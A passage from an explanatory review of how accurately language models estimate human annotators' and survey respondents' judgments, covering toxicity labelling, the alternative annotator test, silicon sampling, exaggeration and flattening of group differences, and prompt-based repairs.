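That is an advantage, but matching a few raters is not very demanding. On a comment that 60% of women call toxic, the average of four labels is typically off by about 24 points. The experiment also defines the truth as the average of the recruited crowd workers' labels, so those labels are unbiased by construction. If the workers differ from women in general, both the labels and the benchmark are wrong in the same way.

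People were worse than the models at estimating a group's judgments, and tended to underestimate how many of its members would object. Women were much less accurate than men at estimating men's judgments, while the gap was smaller when men estimated women's. The proposed explanation is that people picture an unrepresentative part of the other group and also apply their own standards to it, and that these two errors push in the same direction. If the first lowers an estimate by 5 points and the second by 10, the total error is 15 points and its square is 0.0225, whereas squaring the two separately and adding them gives only 0.0125. Amin and colleagues suggest that a model's errors reinforce each other less because they come from different stages of training. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they observed only the total error.

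Averaging more answers from the same model barely helped, because the answers hardly varied. Mixing models from different companies reduced error a little, but the mixture often did worse than the best single model.

Choosing the right model mattered much more. The models differed so much that the choice could determine whether a model did better or worse than people, and bigger models were not always better. Adding definitions of toxicity to the prompt generally improved the open GPT-OSS models, but adding three comments with their true percentages made GPT-5.1 worse.

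Post-training made estimates steadier but shifted them. In Gemma 3 12B, it lowered the variance from about 0.033 to 0.001 and raised the average bias from 1 point to 10. The version without post-training could still have been far off on individual comments, because the reported bias averages signed errors over all comments. An estimate 20 points too high on one comment and another 20 points too low would average to zero bias.

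Other studies also find that models beat individuals more easily than they beat groups. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, counted how many people it took to match GPT-4 on four sets of judgments about English words and sentences. It always took more than one person, but sometimes only two. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, models beat most individual experts at predicting which questionnaire answers go together, but the median prediction of a group of experts beat the general-purpose models. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to surveys and warns that generating too many simulated answers creates false precision.

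### Measuring a model's worth in raters

The break-even formula needs the model's error, which nobody knows before collecting some human labels. A tester could ask ten members of the group to label each of 100 comments, at a cost of roughly $60, and compare their averages with the model's estimates. Part of the difference is noise from having only ten raters. If a share *s* of *m* raters say "toxic", the squared error due to this noise is about

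s(1 − s) / (m − 1)

and the tester should subtract its average over the comments. Suppose the average squared difference is 0.045 and the noise accounts for 0.020. The model's own squared error is then 0.025, so it is typically about 16 points off. With ten raters, noise of 0.020 means that a single label has an error of 0.20, so the model is worth 0.20 / 0.025 = 8 raters per comment.

Skipping the subtraction would make the model look equivalent to only four or five raters. The problem is worse for groups with few raters, as with the Black raters in POPQUORN. With 15 non-binary raters and a true share of 60%, even a perfect estimate would appear about 13 points off. This may partly explain why the models' errors looked slightly larger for non-binary people than for women and men.

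### Where models do worse

Models are likely to be less accurate about groups that appear rarely in their training text. To test this, Amin and colleagues used DICES-350, in which raters judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations. All 16 models in this comparison became less accurate as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. Errors also tended to be larger for Black raters than for white raters, and larger for older age groups than for younger ones.

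Some of that increase may again be noise in the benchmark. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset has 123 raters, of whom 75 have a college degree, 62 are women and 51 are Black or Latino. If these traits were unrelated, only about 16 people would have all three. But noise can't be the only explanation, because several models became more accurate as the group narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to Generation Z men with no more than a high school education. A group's size is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model will do, and it's safer to check each group that matters to the study.

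A model can also score well without distinguishing between groups. If 62% of women and 52% of men would call a comment toxic and a model answers 57% for both, it is only 5 points off for each group but misses the difference between them entirely. Amin and colleagues therefore also measured how well the estimated differences correlated with the real ones across comments. For women and men, the best models did about as well as people. For men and non-binary people, members estimating their own group reached a correlation of 0.31, while three of the models reached only 0.05 to 0.08. Only GPT-5.1, at low to moderate reasoning effort, came close to the human figure, which is itself weak and has a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.49. A study of how men and non-binary people differ should survey both groups.

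Asking a model to reason first can make its estimates worse. One comment contained "MEN ARE TRASH", and 89% of the non-binary raters called it toxic. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B estimated 42%, and its reasoning was that the insult was aimed at men and not at non-binary people. Amin and colleagues use the term *criterion drift* for cases where a model stops estimating how people react and starts applying a rule about what counts as toxic. In the models they inspected, this lowered the estimates. The true average was 63%, so the change helped Qwen3 8B, which averaged 79% without reasoning, but hurt Qwen3 32B, which averaged 61%. It is therefore worth testing on labelled comments whether reasoning improves a model's estimates.

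### A formal test for replacing raters

In many projects, researchers need one label for each comment rather than a percentage, and want to know whether a model can supply it in place of another rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. The test requires at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 texts.

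The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model or that rater agrees better with the others. Suppose Ana and Ben call a comment toxic, Carl doesn't, and the model says "toxic". When the test leaves out Carl, the model wins because it agrees with both Ana and Ben, while Carl agrees with neither. When it leaves out Ana, she and the model each agree with Ben but not Carl, and this tie counts as a win for both.

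Over all the texts, the tester calculates how often the model does at least as well as the rater (ρ_model) and how often the rater does at least as well as the model (ρ_rater). The model beats that rater if a significance test supports

ρ_model > ρ_rater − ε

The margin ε reflects how much cheaper the model is than the human raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.20 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests.

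Because of the margin, a model can pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces. If an expert does at least as well as the model on 80% of texts and the model does at least as well as the expert on 70%, the 10-point difference is within the expert margin. The result also depends heavily on the margin chosen. In one comparison of four models, nearly all passed on every dataset when the margin was above 0.30, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore set the margin before seeing the results.

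On nine of the ten datasets in the original experiments, at least one of the six models passed, but those models, such as GPT-4o, are old now. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models in November 2026 with a related test, which doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly takes three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks that agreement among the three falls by no more than 10% of the human disagreement. If agreement among people is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement in the mixed panel may fall to 0.34. Models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% when each model used its most successful prompt. The 47% is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts gave each model several chances to pass.

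Images with known correct labels provided a check on the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### Errors that differ by group

Both tests average over texts, so a model can pass them even if it is worse than people on one group's texts. In an invented example, 10% of texts are in AAVE, and human raters mislabel 10% of the texts in either dialect. A model mislabels 5% of the SAE texts and 20% of the AAVE ones. Its overall error rate is 6.5%, lower than the raters' 10%, although it makes twice as many mistakes as they do on AAVE. A test sample of 100 texts would contain about ten in AAVE, and the model would mislabel about two of them, far too few to reveal the problem. The tester needs a separate sample of perhaps 100 AAVE texts, along with a matched-pair test.

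The tests also average over raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the best possible score in their test by always predicting the majority vote, or the mean for numeric labels. If seven of nine raters are white and two are Black, a model can get a perfect score by agreeing with the white raters wherever the two groups disagree. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to minority raters, but the researcher has to decide to do so and choose the weights.

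Omar and colleagues found signs of this in DICES-350. Four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latino raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups. This is weak evidence that the three models misjudge Latino raters in particular, because the failures were narrow and each model had 13 chances to fail. But the results show that a model can pass when raters are pooled and still fail within a group.

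When one label is rare, a model might pass without ever using it. In one dataset, raters gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency, and Calderon and colleagues note that a model giving every summary that score would pass because of the ties. Similarly, most comments in a random online sample are harmless, so a model that never labels a comment toxic might pass. Weighting the rarer label more heavily helps, as does reporting how many of the toxic comments the model found.

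Neither test can detect mistakes that the model and the raters share, and ordinary validation can't either. Hiring people doesn't automatically solve this, because raters from outside a group also misjudge what its members find harmful. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the targeted group rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Someone who wants a particular group's judgments and doesn't trust the model needs raters from that group.

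### Accuracy and the claim to be asked

Amin and colleagues write that in high-stakes decisions, or decisions about values, the direct participation of the people affected may matter more than statistical accuracy. If a platform used a model to decide which insults against non-binary people to delete, non-binary users could object that nobody asked them, even if the model estimated their judgments to within 3 points. Voters would object for the same reason if a government replaced an election with a very accurate forecast. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly allows a model to replace people when stakes are low and the thing to be rated is well defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard in areas such as safety and mental health.

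Asking people also provides information that an estimate of their answers does not. They can say that a question is badly worded, or explain why a comment that looks harmless is harmful. Their views may have changed since the model's training text was written, and only new answers from people would show that.

Still, paid labelling gives raters little influence. The non-binary raters in the toxicity study received $1.40 for judging 24 comments against a definition they had no part in writing, so replacing them with a model would take away very little of it. If a platform owes the people affected a say, it should involve them in writing the rules on what gets deleted, whether people or a model apply them.

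## Simulating survey respondents from group descriptions

In a survey simulation, a model answers as one described person after another, and the researcher treats the answers as if they came from a sample of people. Asking a model to estimate what share of women would call a comment toxic produces a single number. With simulated answers, the researcher can also study the spread of opinion and the differences between groups, but only if the answers vary as real ones do.

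### From profiles to answers

Researchers usually take the profiles from an existing survey, which gives the simulated sample a realistic mix of people and supplies real answers for comparison. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) took its profiles from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and from a round of the World Values Survey that covered 63 countries. An American profile gave the person's age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. The prompt listed these traits, told the model to predict how "this specific person" would answer, and gave the question with its options. The model had to reply with one letter or number or, in a second version of the prompt, give a probability for every option.

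After running all the profiles, the researcher removes unusable replies and weights the rest to match each group's share of the population. The researcher also needs to count the unusable replies, because there can be many. Llama-3.1-8B failed to give valid probabilities 85% of the time on the World Values Survey, whose questions often have ten-point scales.

The last step is to compare the simulated answers with real ones. Matching the overall result doesn't guarantee a match on anything else. Suppose a survey has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of each group supports a policy. If 90% of the simulated men and 30% of the simulated women support it, the overall figure is exactly right, but both group figures are off by 30 points.

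### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They turned real participants' profiles from the American National Election Studies, a large election survey, into short first-person descriptions, which GPT-3 continued. In one test, GPT-3 listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans, and human readers compared its lists with human-written ones. In another, it completed a sentence about how the person voted in 2012, 2016 or 2020. The third test compared how strongly traits and attitudes were associated in the simulated and real answers.

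The simulated votes correlated with the reported ones at 0.90 or more in all three elections. GPT-3's training text ended before the 2020 election, so the model could not have simply memorised that year's survey. But votes are a favourable case, because the descriptions included each person's party and ideology, and knowing that someone is a strong Republican is usually enough to guess their vote.

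Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, gave ChatGPT personas with demographic and political traits and asked how warmly each person felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in an election survey of real people, but the simulated ratings varied less. Regressions on the two sets of data often gave significantly different coefficients, so a researcher could not reliably use the simulated data to learn, for example, whether older people feel warmer towards a group than younger people do. The same prompt also gave different results three months later. According to Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, later researchers have mostly cited the study for its accurate averages, although its subtitle refers to the perils of large language models.

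### Variation within and between groups

*Flattening* means showing less variety within a group than its members have. *Exaggeration* means making group membership explain more of people's answers than it does in reality. Both definitions rest on the fact that the variance of answers splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

The share that group membership explains, called η² (eta squared), is the second part divided by the total. Take an invented question on which people rate a policy from 0 to 100, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans:

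| | Party averages | Standard deviation within each party | Variance within | Variance between | Share explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 and 40 | 30 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Model A | 60 and 40 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Model B | 70 and 30 | 15 | 225 | 400 | 64% |
| Model C | 55 and 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

Model A gets both party averages right but makes the members of each party much too alike, so party explains half of the variation (η² = 0.5) when it should explain a tenth. Model B also makes members too alike, and it doubles the gap between the parties. Model C halves the gap, but party still explains half of the variation because members of the same party hardly differ. All three models understate the variety within parties and overstate how much party explains. Because a high η² doesn't show whether a model has widened or narrowed the gap between groups, a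 study also needs to report that gap and the spread within groups.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that flattening occurs because training rewards likely answers, and the most likely answer for a group leaves out its less common views. They also point out that text rarely states who wrote it, so a model learns what follows "a blind person" from passages that mention blindness, many of them written by sighted people. In studies with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities, they found that four models gave less varied answers than members of the groups did. For some groups, the models' answers also resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than members' own answers. These were free-text answers, where variety is easier to lose than on a three-option survey question.

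### Evidence that models exaggerate

Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with about 100 profiles per question. One question was whether it is better for everyone if the man works outside the home and the woman looks after the family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's answers to questions of this kind, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation among real people and up to 67% in the models. Among real people, the proportion with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. A bank that relied on the simulation would wrongly conclude that its customers' trust depends on their politics.

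These examples are extreme. Across all combinations of question and trait in the American survey, the median excess over the human share was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Sample size may account for much of this excess. If 100 simulated people fall into seven political categories, η² averages about 6% even when their answers are random, because each category has only a dozen or so people and the category averages differ by chance. The human shares have almost none of this inflation because they come from thousands of respondents. Chance could easily produce an excess of 3 points, though it can't explain a rise from 10% to 60%.

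The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. Small samples also inflate these ratios, but some gaps are much too large to be explained that way. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, education groups differed by less than 5 points in reality and by 74 points in the simulation. When both models gave probabilities, Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku, so switching to the more capable model wouldn't have helped.

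To test whether the profiles helped predict individuals' answers, Chen and colleagues used half of the real respondents to build a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar traits. On the American questions, the table correctly predicted 58.9% of the other half's answers. The best model only matched it, while a simple regression on the same traits reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%.

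In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) had three leading models answer questions from ten US and Canadian surveys as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Giving every group the survey's overall average would have been more accurate than using the models' separate answers for each group. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

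Both comparisons are harsh in that the lookup table and the overall average come from real answers to the same question, which someone simulating a survey because nobody has asked the question won't have. A model whose estimates were all ten points too high could also lose to the overall average even if it got every difference between groups right. But Ratto found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and a constant error can't explain that.

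### Party, rare groups and the order of the profile

An unfinished draft by Shor and colleagues compares language models' answers on 30 policy issues with those of more than 17,000 Americans surveyed in 2021. Its abstract mentions 18 models, but its tables list about 30. The models relied heavily on the respondent's party and much less on other traits. When Shor and colleagues placed real and simulated respondents on a common political scale, the simulated parties were further apart than the real ones for 26 of 27 models. Every model also had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the median error was 29 points for Republicans and about 10 for Democrats.

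Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls substantially for rare groups such as Black Republicans. Their detailed results, which come from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, support this on one measure but not on the other:

| | People in the survey | Average error | Issues with the majority on the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 50% |
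| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 90% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was no better than chance at predicting whether most Black Republicans supported a policy, but its average error for them was slightly smaller than for white Republicans. This may be because Black Republicans are more evenly divided. If 45% of a group supports a policy, an error of 10 points can put the majority on the wrong side, whereas at 20% it takes an error of more than 30 points. The results are therefore a good reason not to use the model to simulate this group, but only weak evidence that the group's rarity caused the poor predictions.

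The order of the details in a profile also affected the answers. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 200 profiles with their details in 100 random orders. Simulated support for reducing police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, so the order could determine which side had the majority. Support on an abortion question about exceptions for rape, incest and the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. The range was more than 10 points on 13 of the 30 issues.

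Those are the two most extreme results out of 100. The standard deviation across orders was only 1.3 to 4.0 points, so two random orders would usually differ by a few points, and ordinary variation between runs may account for some of that. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of changing the prompt separately from variation between runs in newer models. Rewriting the same profile as a sentence instead of a list changed about 9% of individual answers from Haiku and Sonnet, compared with 1% to 3% when the same prompt was repeated. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10%.

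The Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, reached similar conclusions about "digital twins", which are simulated versions of individual people. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. This matches the pattern of Model B, with groups too far apart and too little disagreement overall. Pew interviews only real people for its own polls, so it has some stake in the result, but it has published its prompts and a list of the traits in its profiles.

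### Evidence that the description hardly matters

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found something close to the opposite in Mistral-7B, a small open model without post-training. Each prompt described a person by two traits, such as being 18 to 29 years old and a Democrat, followed by a question from Pew's surveys. Robbani recorded the probability of each answer letter and compared the result with the answers of real people who had both traits. To test how much the description matters, Robbani replaced the whole identity, A, with another, B, and calculated

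gain = W(answers as A, real answers of B) − W(answers as B, real answers of B)

W is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no question, it is the difference between the two percentages of "yes". If describing the right group helps, the second distance is smaller than the first and the gain is positive.

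The average gain was about 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37, so telling the model that it was answering for a completely different group removed less than 2% of its error. The reduction reached 3.9% for a post-trained version of Mistral. On one question, the real answers of 18-to-29-year-olds and 50-to-64-year-olds differed by 11 points, but the model's answers differed by only 1.7.

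Mistral's internal states contained more information about the groups than its answers reflected. Robbani measured how far apart the groups were inside the model and how far apart their real answers were. The two sets of distances correlated at up to about 0.63, depending on the part of the network. Predicting a group's answers directly from these internal states was also more accurate than using the model's own answers. For groups defined by age and party, it lowered the average error from 0.300 to 0.211. This is still a poor substitute for a survey, because averaging other groups' real answers to the same question gave an error of only 0.133.

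### How both results could be true

The two sets of experiments used very different prompts and different models. Chen and colleagues listed seven traits, including both party and political views, and told the model to base its prediction only on that profile, which encourages it to treat the traits as decisive. Robbani mentioned two traits in a short text before asking the question. Of the models Chen and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B was the closest in size to Mistral-7B, and it had some of the smallest excesses, about 3 points in each survey when it gave single answers.

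Turning probabilities into answers can also exaggerate differences between groups, just as it can turn a small gap between dialects into different toxicity labels. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 48% for one group and 52% for another, Robbani's method would measure a difference of 4 points. If a program records only the most likely answers, group membership explains 100% of the variation. Chen and colleagues sampled single answers at a temperature of 1, which avoids this problem in principle. But a post-trained model that puts 95% of the probability on one letter will give nearly uniform answers within a group even with sampling.

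The measures can give conflicting results for the same answers. For Model C, changing a person's party moves the average answer by only half as much as it should, yet party explains five times as much of the variation (η²) as it does among people.

Robbani's gain can also be small when the answers move a lot, because it measures movement towards the truth. For example, suppose 40% of group A and 60% of group B would answer yes to each of two questions. On the first, the model answers 20% for A and 80% for B, which gives a gain of 40 − 20 = 20 points. On the second, it answers 80% for A and 20% for B, which gives 20 − 40 = −20. The average gain is zero, although switching the group moved the model's answer by 60 points on both questions. The paper's abstract describes the result as how far predictions move, which isn't quite what the formula measures. The example with the two age groups suggests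 that Mistral's answers did change very little, but it covers only one question.

The choice of questions probably matters too. Ratto found that the same models compressed differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. On specific questions, they erased differences in people's experiences, such as access to services, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. A model has plausibly learned stereotypes about who supports traditional gender roles but not about who has trouble getting a doctor's appointment. If so, a study that mostly asks about contested political issues would find exaggeration, while one that averages over hundreds of varied questions might find that the group description has little effect on the answers.

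These explanations don't account for all the results. If models rely mainly on party, as Shor and colleagues found, then changing an identity that includes a party should have had a large effect in Robbani's experiments. But the gain was only 0.002 for identities combining religion and party, compared with 0.019 for those combining education and income. Studies of party also disagree about the direction of the error. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, built digital twins for *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* and found that they pulled the parties' answers towards an even split, whereas Pew's twins tended to exaggerate group differences. Ratto found that different models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

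Settling this would take an experiment that gives the same models the same questions with both kinds of prompt, and reports the size and direction of the gap between groups and the spread within each group. Until then, researchers can't rely on a standard correction, such as halving every difference between groups, because it would further shrink differences that are already too small. Anyone who needs group differences has to check the simulated ones against real people's answers to similar questions.

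### Overall results, experiments and pilot studies

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from overall results. Verasight's twins were within about 2 points of its real surveys on approval of President Trump and on which party people would vote for in congressional elections, but the error on other questions was as large as 12.8 points. In Shor and colleagues' draft, the best models had a median error of 6.5 points across the 30 issues, and the models correctly identified which side had the majority on 63% to 93% of the issues.

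Chen and colleagues also report a good match to the overall distribution of answers when the models gave probabilities. They measured it with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. On the American questions the divergence was between 0.011 and 0.023, which they call "essentially the human distribution". That seems generous, because by the usual definition a divergence of 0.011 on an evenly split yes-or-no question corresponds to an error of about 12 percentage points. The match was much worse when the models gave single answers, with divergences of up to 0.09, or about 33 points on such a question. Asking for probabilities is therefore better for anyone who needs only the overall result and has a model that can give probabilities reliably.

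Elections test whether simulated respondents can predict results that a model can't recall from old surveys. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with averages of real polls from the same day in 14 Senate races in 2026. The simulated polls had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the parties, compared with 6.4 points for the real polling averages. That is fairly impressive for a method that interviews no one, although a state's past elections are already a good guide to its next one.

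Simulated samples can be accurate overall but much less accurate for subgroups. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, also for Verasight, Morris and Leff (2026) found overall errors within 4 points, but typical errors of about 10 points for subgroups and up to 30 for the smallest. Richer descriptions of each person may improve accuracy. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports results for digital twins, which simulate individual people, relative to how well those people matched their own answers when asked again. Twins built from interviews matched people's answers 85% as well, and twins built from long surveys 88% as well.

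Predicting the average effect of an experiment is in some ways easier than predicting opinion. An effect is the difference between two conditions, so an error that is the same in both cancels out. If a message raises real support for a policy from 35% to 45%, a model that predicts a rise from 50% to 60% overestimates support by 15 points in both conditions but still gets the 10-point effect right. Flattening doesn't directly change the average effect either, though it could hide that the message raises support among some people and lowers it among others.

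Some early successes reproduced well-known experiments in behavioural economics, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer. Models may have read about those results. To address this objection, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects in total. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, about as well as human forecasters' predictions or better. For unpublished experiments, which couldn't have been in the training text, the correlation was 0.90.

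This is the strongest result in favour of simulation. It shows that GPT-4 was good at ranking effects, but a correlation doesn't show that it predicted their sizes correctly. If every prediction were three times too large, the correlation would be just as high, but a researcher who used the predictions to decide how many people to recruit would recruit far too few. The experiments were also survey experiments, in which people read something and answer questions, so the result may not apply to what people do outside a survey.

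Simulated respondents can also help test a questionnaire before a survey starts. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a 2026 report by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, lists this among the possible uses. A few hundred simulated people can reveal a broken skip pattern, such as a question about children that also goes to people who have said they have none. Their answers don't need to be accurate for this, only varied enough to reach every branch of the questionnaire.

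Simulated respondents are less suitable for finding out whether people will misread a question or lose patience with it. A model doesn't get tired after 40 questions, and Tjuatja and colleagues found that models generally don't reproduce the ways wording sways human respondents. A pilot with even 20 real people is better for this.

Simulated respondents are more promising for choosing what to test. A charity with 30 draft appeals and enough money to test five could have a model predict the effect of each, then run the experiment on people with the top five. It should add one or two low-ranked appeals to check the ranking. If the model ranks the appeals badly, the charity may miss its best one, but the effects it reports will still come from real people.

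## Trying to repair a simulation with richer profiles, prompts or survey data

Researchers have tried repairs ranging from rewording a question, which takes almost no effort, to interviewing a thousand people or retraining the model. Most of these repairs reduce one kind of error and do little about the others, so the choice depends on which error a study can't tolerate.

### Rewording the prompt

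Models with post-training tend to choose socially approved answers more often than people do. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models answer ten questions from the American National Election Studies as 5,441 simulated people. They measured how far the simulated answers leaned towards the approved side compared with the real ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's simulated respondents favoured more government help with health insurance costs about 20 percentage points more often than real respondents did, a gap of 0.20.

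The most useful change was to ask what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think. On its own, this reduced the average size of the gap from 0.20 to 0.16 in GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.31 to 0.25 in Llama-3.1-8B. It did not help Llama-3.1-70B, which already supported gay marriage less often than real respondents and moved further away from them. Reversing the statements, telling the model to value logic, and promising that nobody would judge the answers, which is standard in human surveys on sensitive topics, had no consistent benefit. The promise widened the average gap in GPT-4.1-mini to 0.26.

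Rewording helped on the same questions in the 2020 and 2024 surveys. But when Chapala and colleagues tried it on ten questions in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, it clearly reduced the bias in all three countries for only two of the questions. On every question that had an approved side, the approved answer was also the more left-wing one, so the change may partly correct a political lean.

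Other prompts are meant to make overly uniform answers more varied. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, had models write five claims about the question for each of a person's traits, summarise where the claims conflict, and then answer. The answers became more varied, and in five of nine combinations of model and topic their distribution was closer to the real one than with either of two simpler prompts. Accuracy for individuals stayed only slightly above chance, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 40% to 30% on questions about gender. On half the questions, the claims all took the same side whatever the person's traits, so the prompt gave the model no opposing view to use in its answer.

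### Asking for percentages

A researcher who needs only a group's overall answers can ask the model to state the percentages directly, for example as "A: 25%, B: 45%, C: 30%". *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this method with having the model write 30 answers in a row and with reading the probabilities of the answer letters. The table shows the average share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. If every option were given the same percentage, 36.3% of answers would have to change.

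| | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the percentages | 22.9% | 24.4% | 29.1% |
| Writes out 30 answers | 27.8% | 32.8% | 31.8% |
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 55.0% | 49.5% | 45.5% |

Part of the difference between the first two rows is sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by 11.5% on average. Sampling noise can't explain the errors in the letter probabilities, which were badly wrong even when the model was given a coin's exact bias and asked to simulate a flip.

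Adding the group's real answers to five similar questions reduced the error for every model except GPT-3.5. It also weakened a stereotype about Democrats. Models told to answer as Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a given book in 25% of answers, when the real figure was 12%. But the best models were only slightly better than crowd workers guessing other people's opinions, and Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

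Asking a model to state percentages directly, instead of simulating individuals, can also improve its estimates of differences between groups. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) simulated each person in a separate conversation and compared the results with a survey in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. In the survey, adults under 35 were lonelier than those aged 65 or over in all four countries. In France the difference was 1.00 point on a scale from 3 to 9. GPT-5.6 Terra's simulated people differed by only 0.23 points, while its direct estimate was 0.95. Mistral Small 4 simulated the older group as lonelier by 0.93 points, but its direct estimates put the two groups almost level. Both models estimated the age gap more accurately in every country when asked directly, though some of the improvement may be because the two prompts also asked for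 different kinds of output.

Percentages for two separate questions don't show whether the same people hold both views, so anyone who wants to study how answers to different questions are related still needs simulated individuals.

### Choosing which traits to disclose

Telling the model everything the researcher knows about a person seems like a natural repair. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) tested this on two surveys of Americans, one about economic inequality and one about national identity. Every prompt contained eight of a person's earlier answers. Some prompts added the person's 15 recorded traits, and others instead added the traits of a randomly chosen respondent, which is the shuffled-profile control suggested earlier for annotation.

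The profile hardly changed the overall results. Without it, the answers of 11 open models were 22 to 51 percentage points away from the real distributions, and adding it improved the median model by less than one point. Someone else's profile helped about as much. These models' answers came from the probabilities of the answer options, much like the method that did worst in Meister and colleagues' comparison, so a different way of asking might have reduced the large error the models had without the profile.

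Comparisons between groups did need the right profile. On the inequality survey, the median model reproduced 23% of the real group differences without a profile, 42% with the respondent's own profile and 12% with someone else's. A simple regression given the same information reproduced about 82%, although it also learned from other people's answers to the same questions.

The improvement came mostly from the labels in the prompt. In the survey, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks or funds outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. When Wang and colleagues grouped the shuffled simulated answers by the income stated in the prompt, the difference was 51 points. It was 2 points when they grouped the same answers by real income, even though the prompts still contained each person's own earlier answers.

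Labels work fairly well for people's circumstances but badly for their attitudes. With the correct profile, the median model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in opinion. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, and seven of the 11 models got the direction wrong. Most of the simulated differences were much too small, whereas Chen and colleagues found exaggerated differences.

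It therefore makes sense to disclose the traits that define the groups a study will compare, and few others. Without religion in the profile, the median model reproduced 13% of religious differences, down from 23%, while comparisons on the remaining traits got only slightly worse. Adding detail also reduces respondents' privacy. Four traits alone made 0.1% of respondents unique in the public data file, but the same traits combined with eight answers made 90% unique.

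### Adding attitudes

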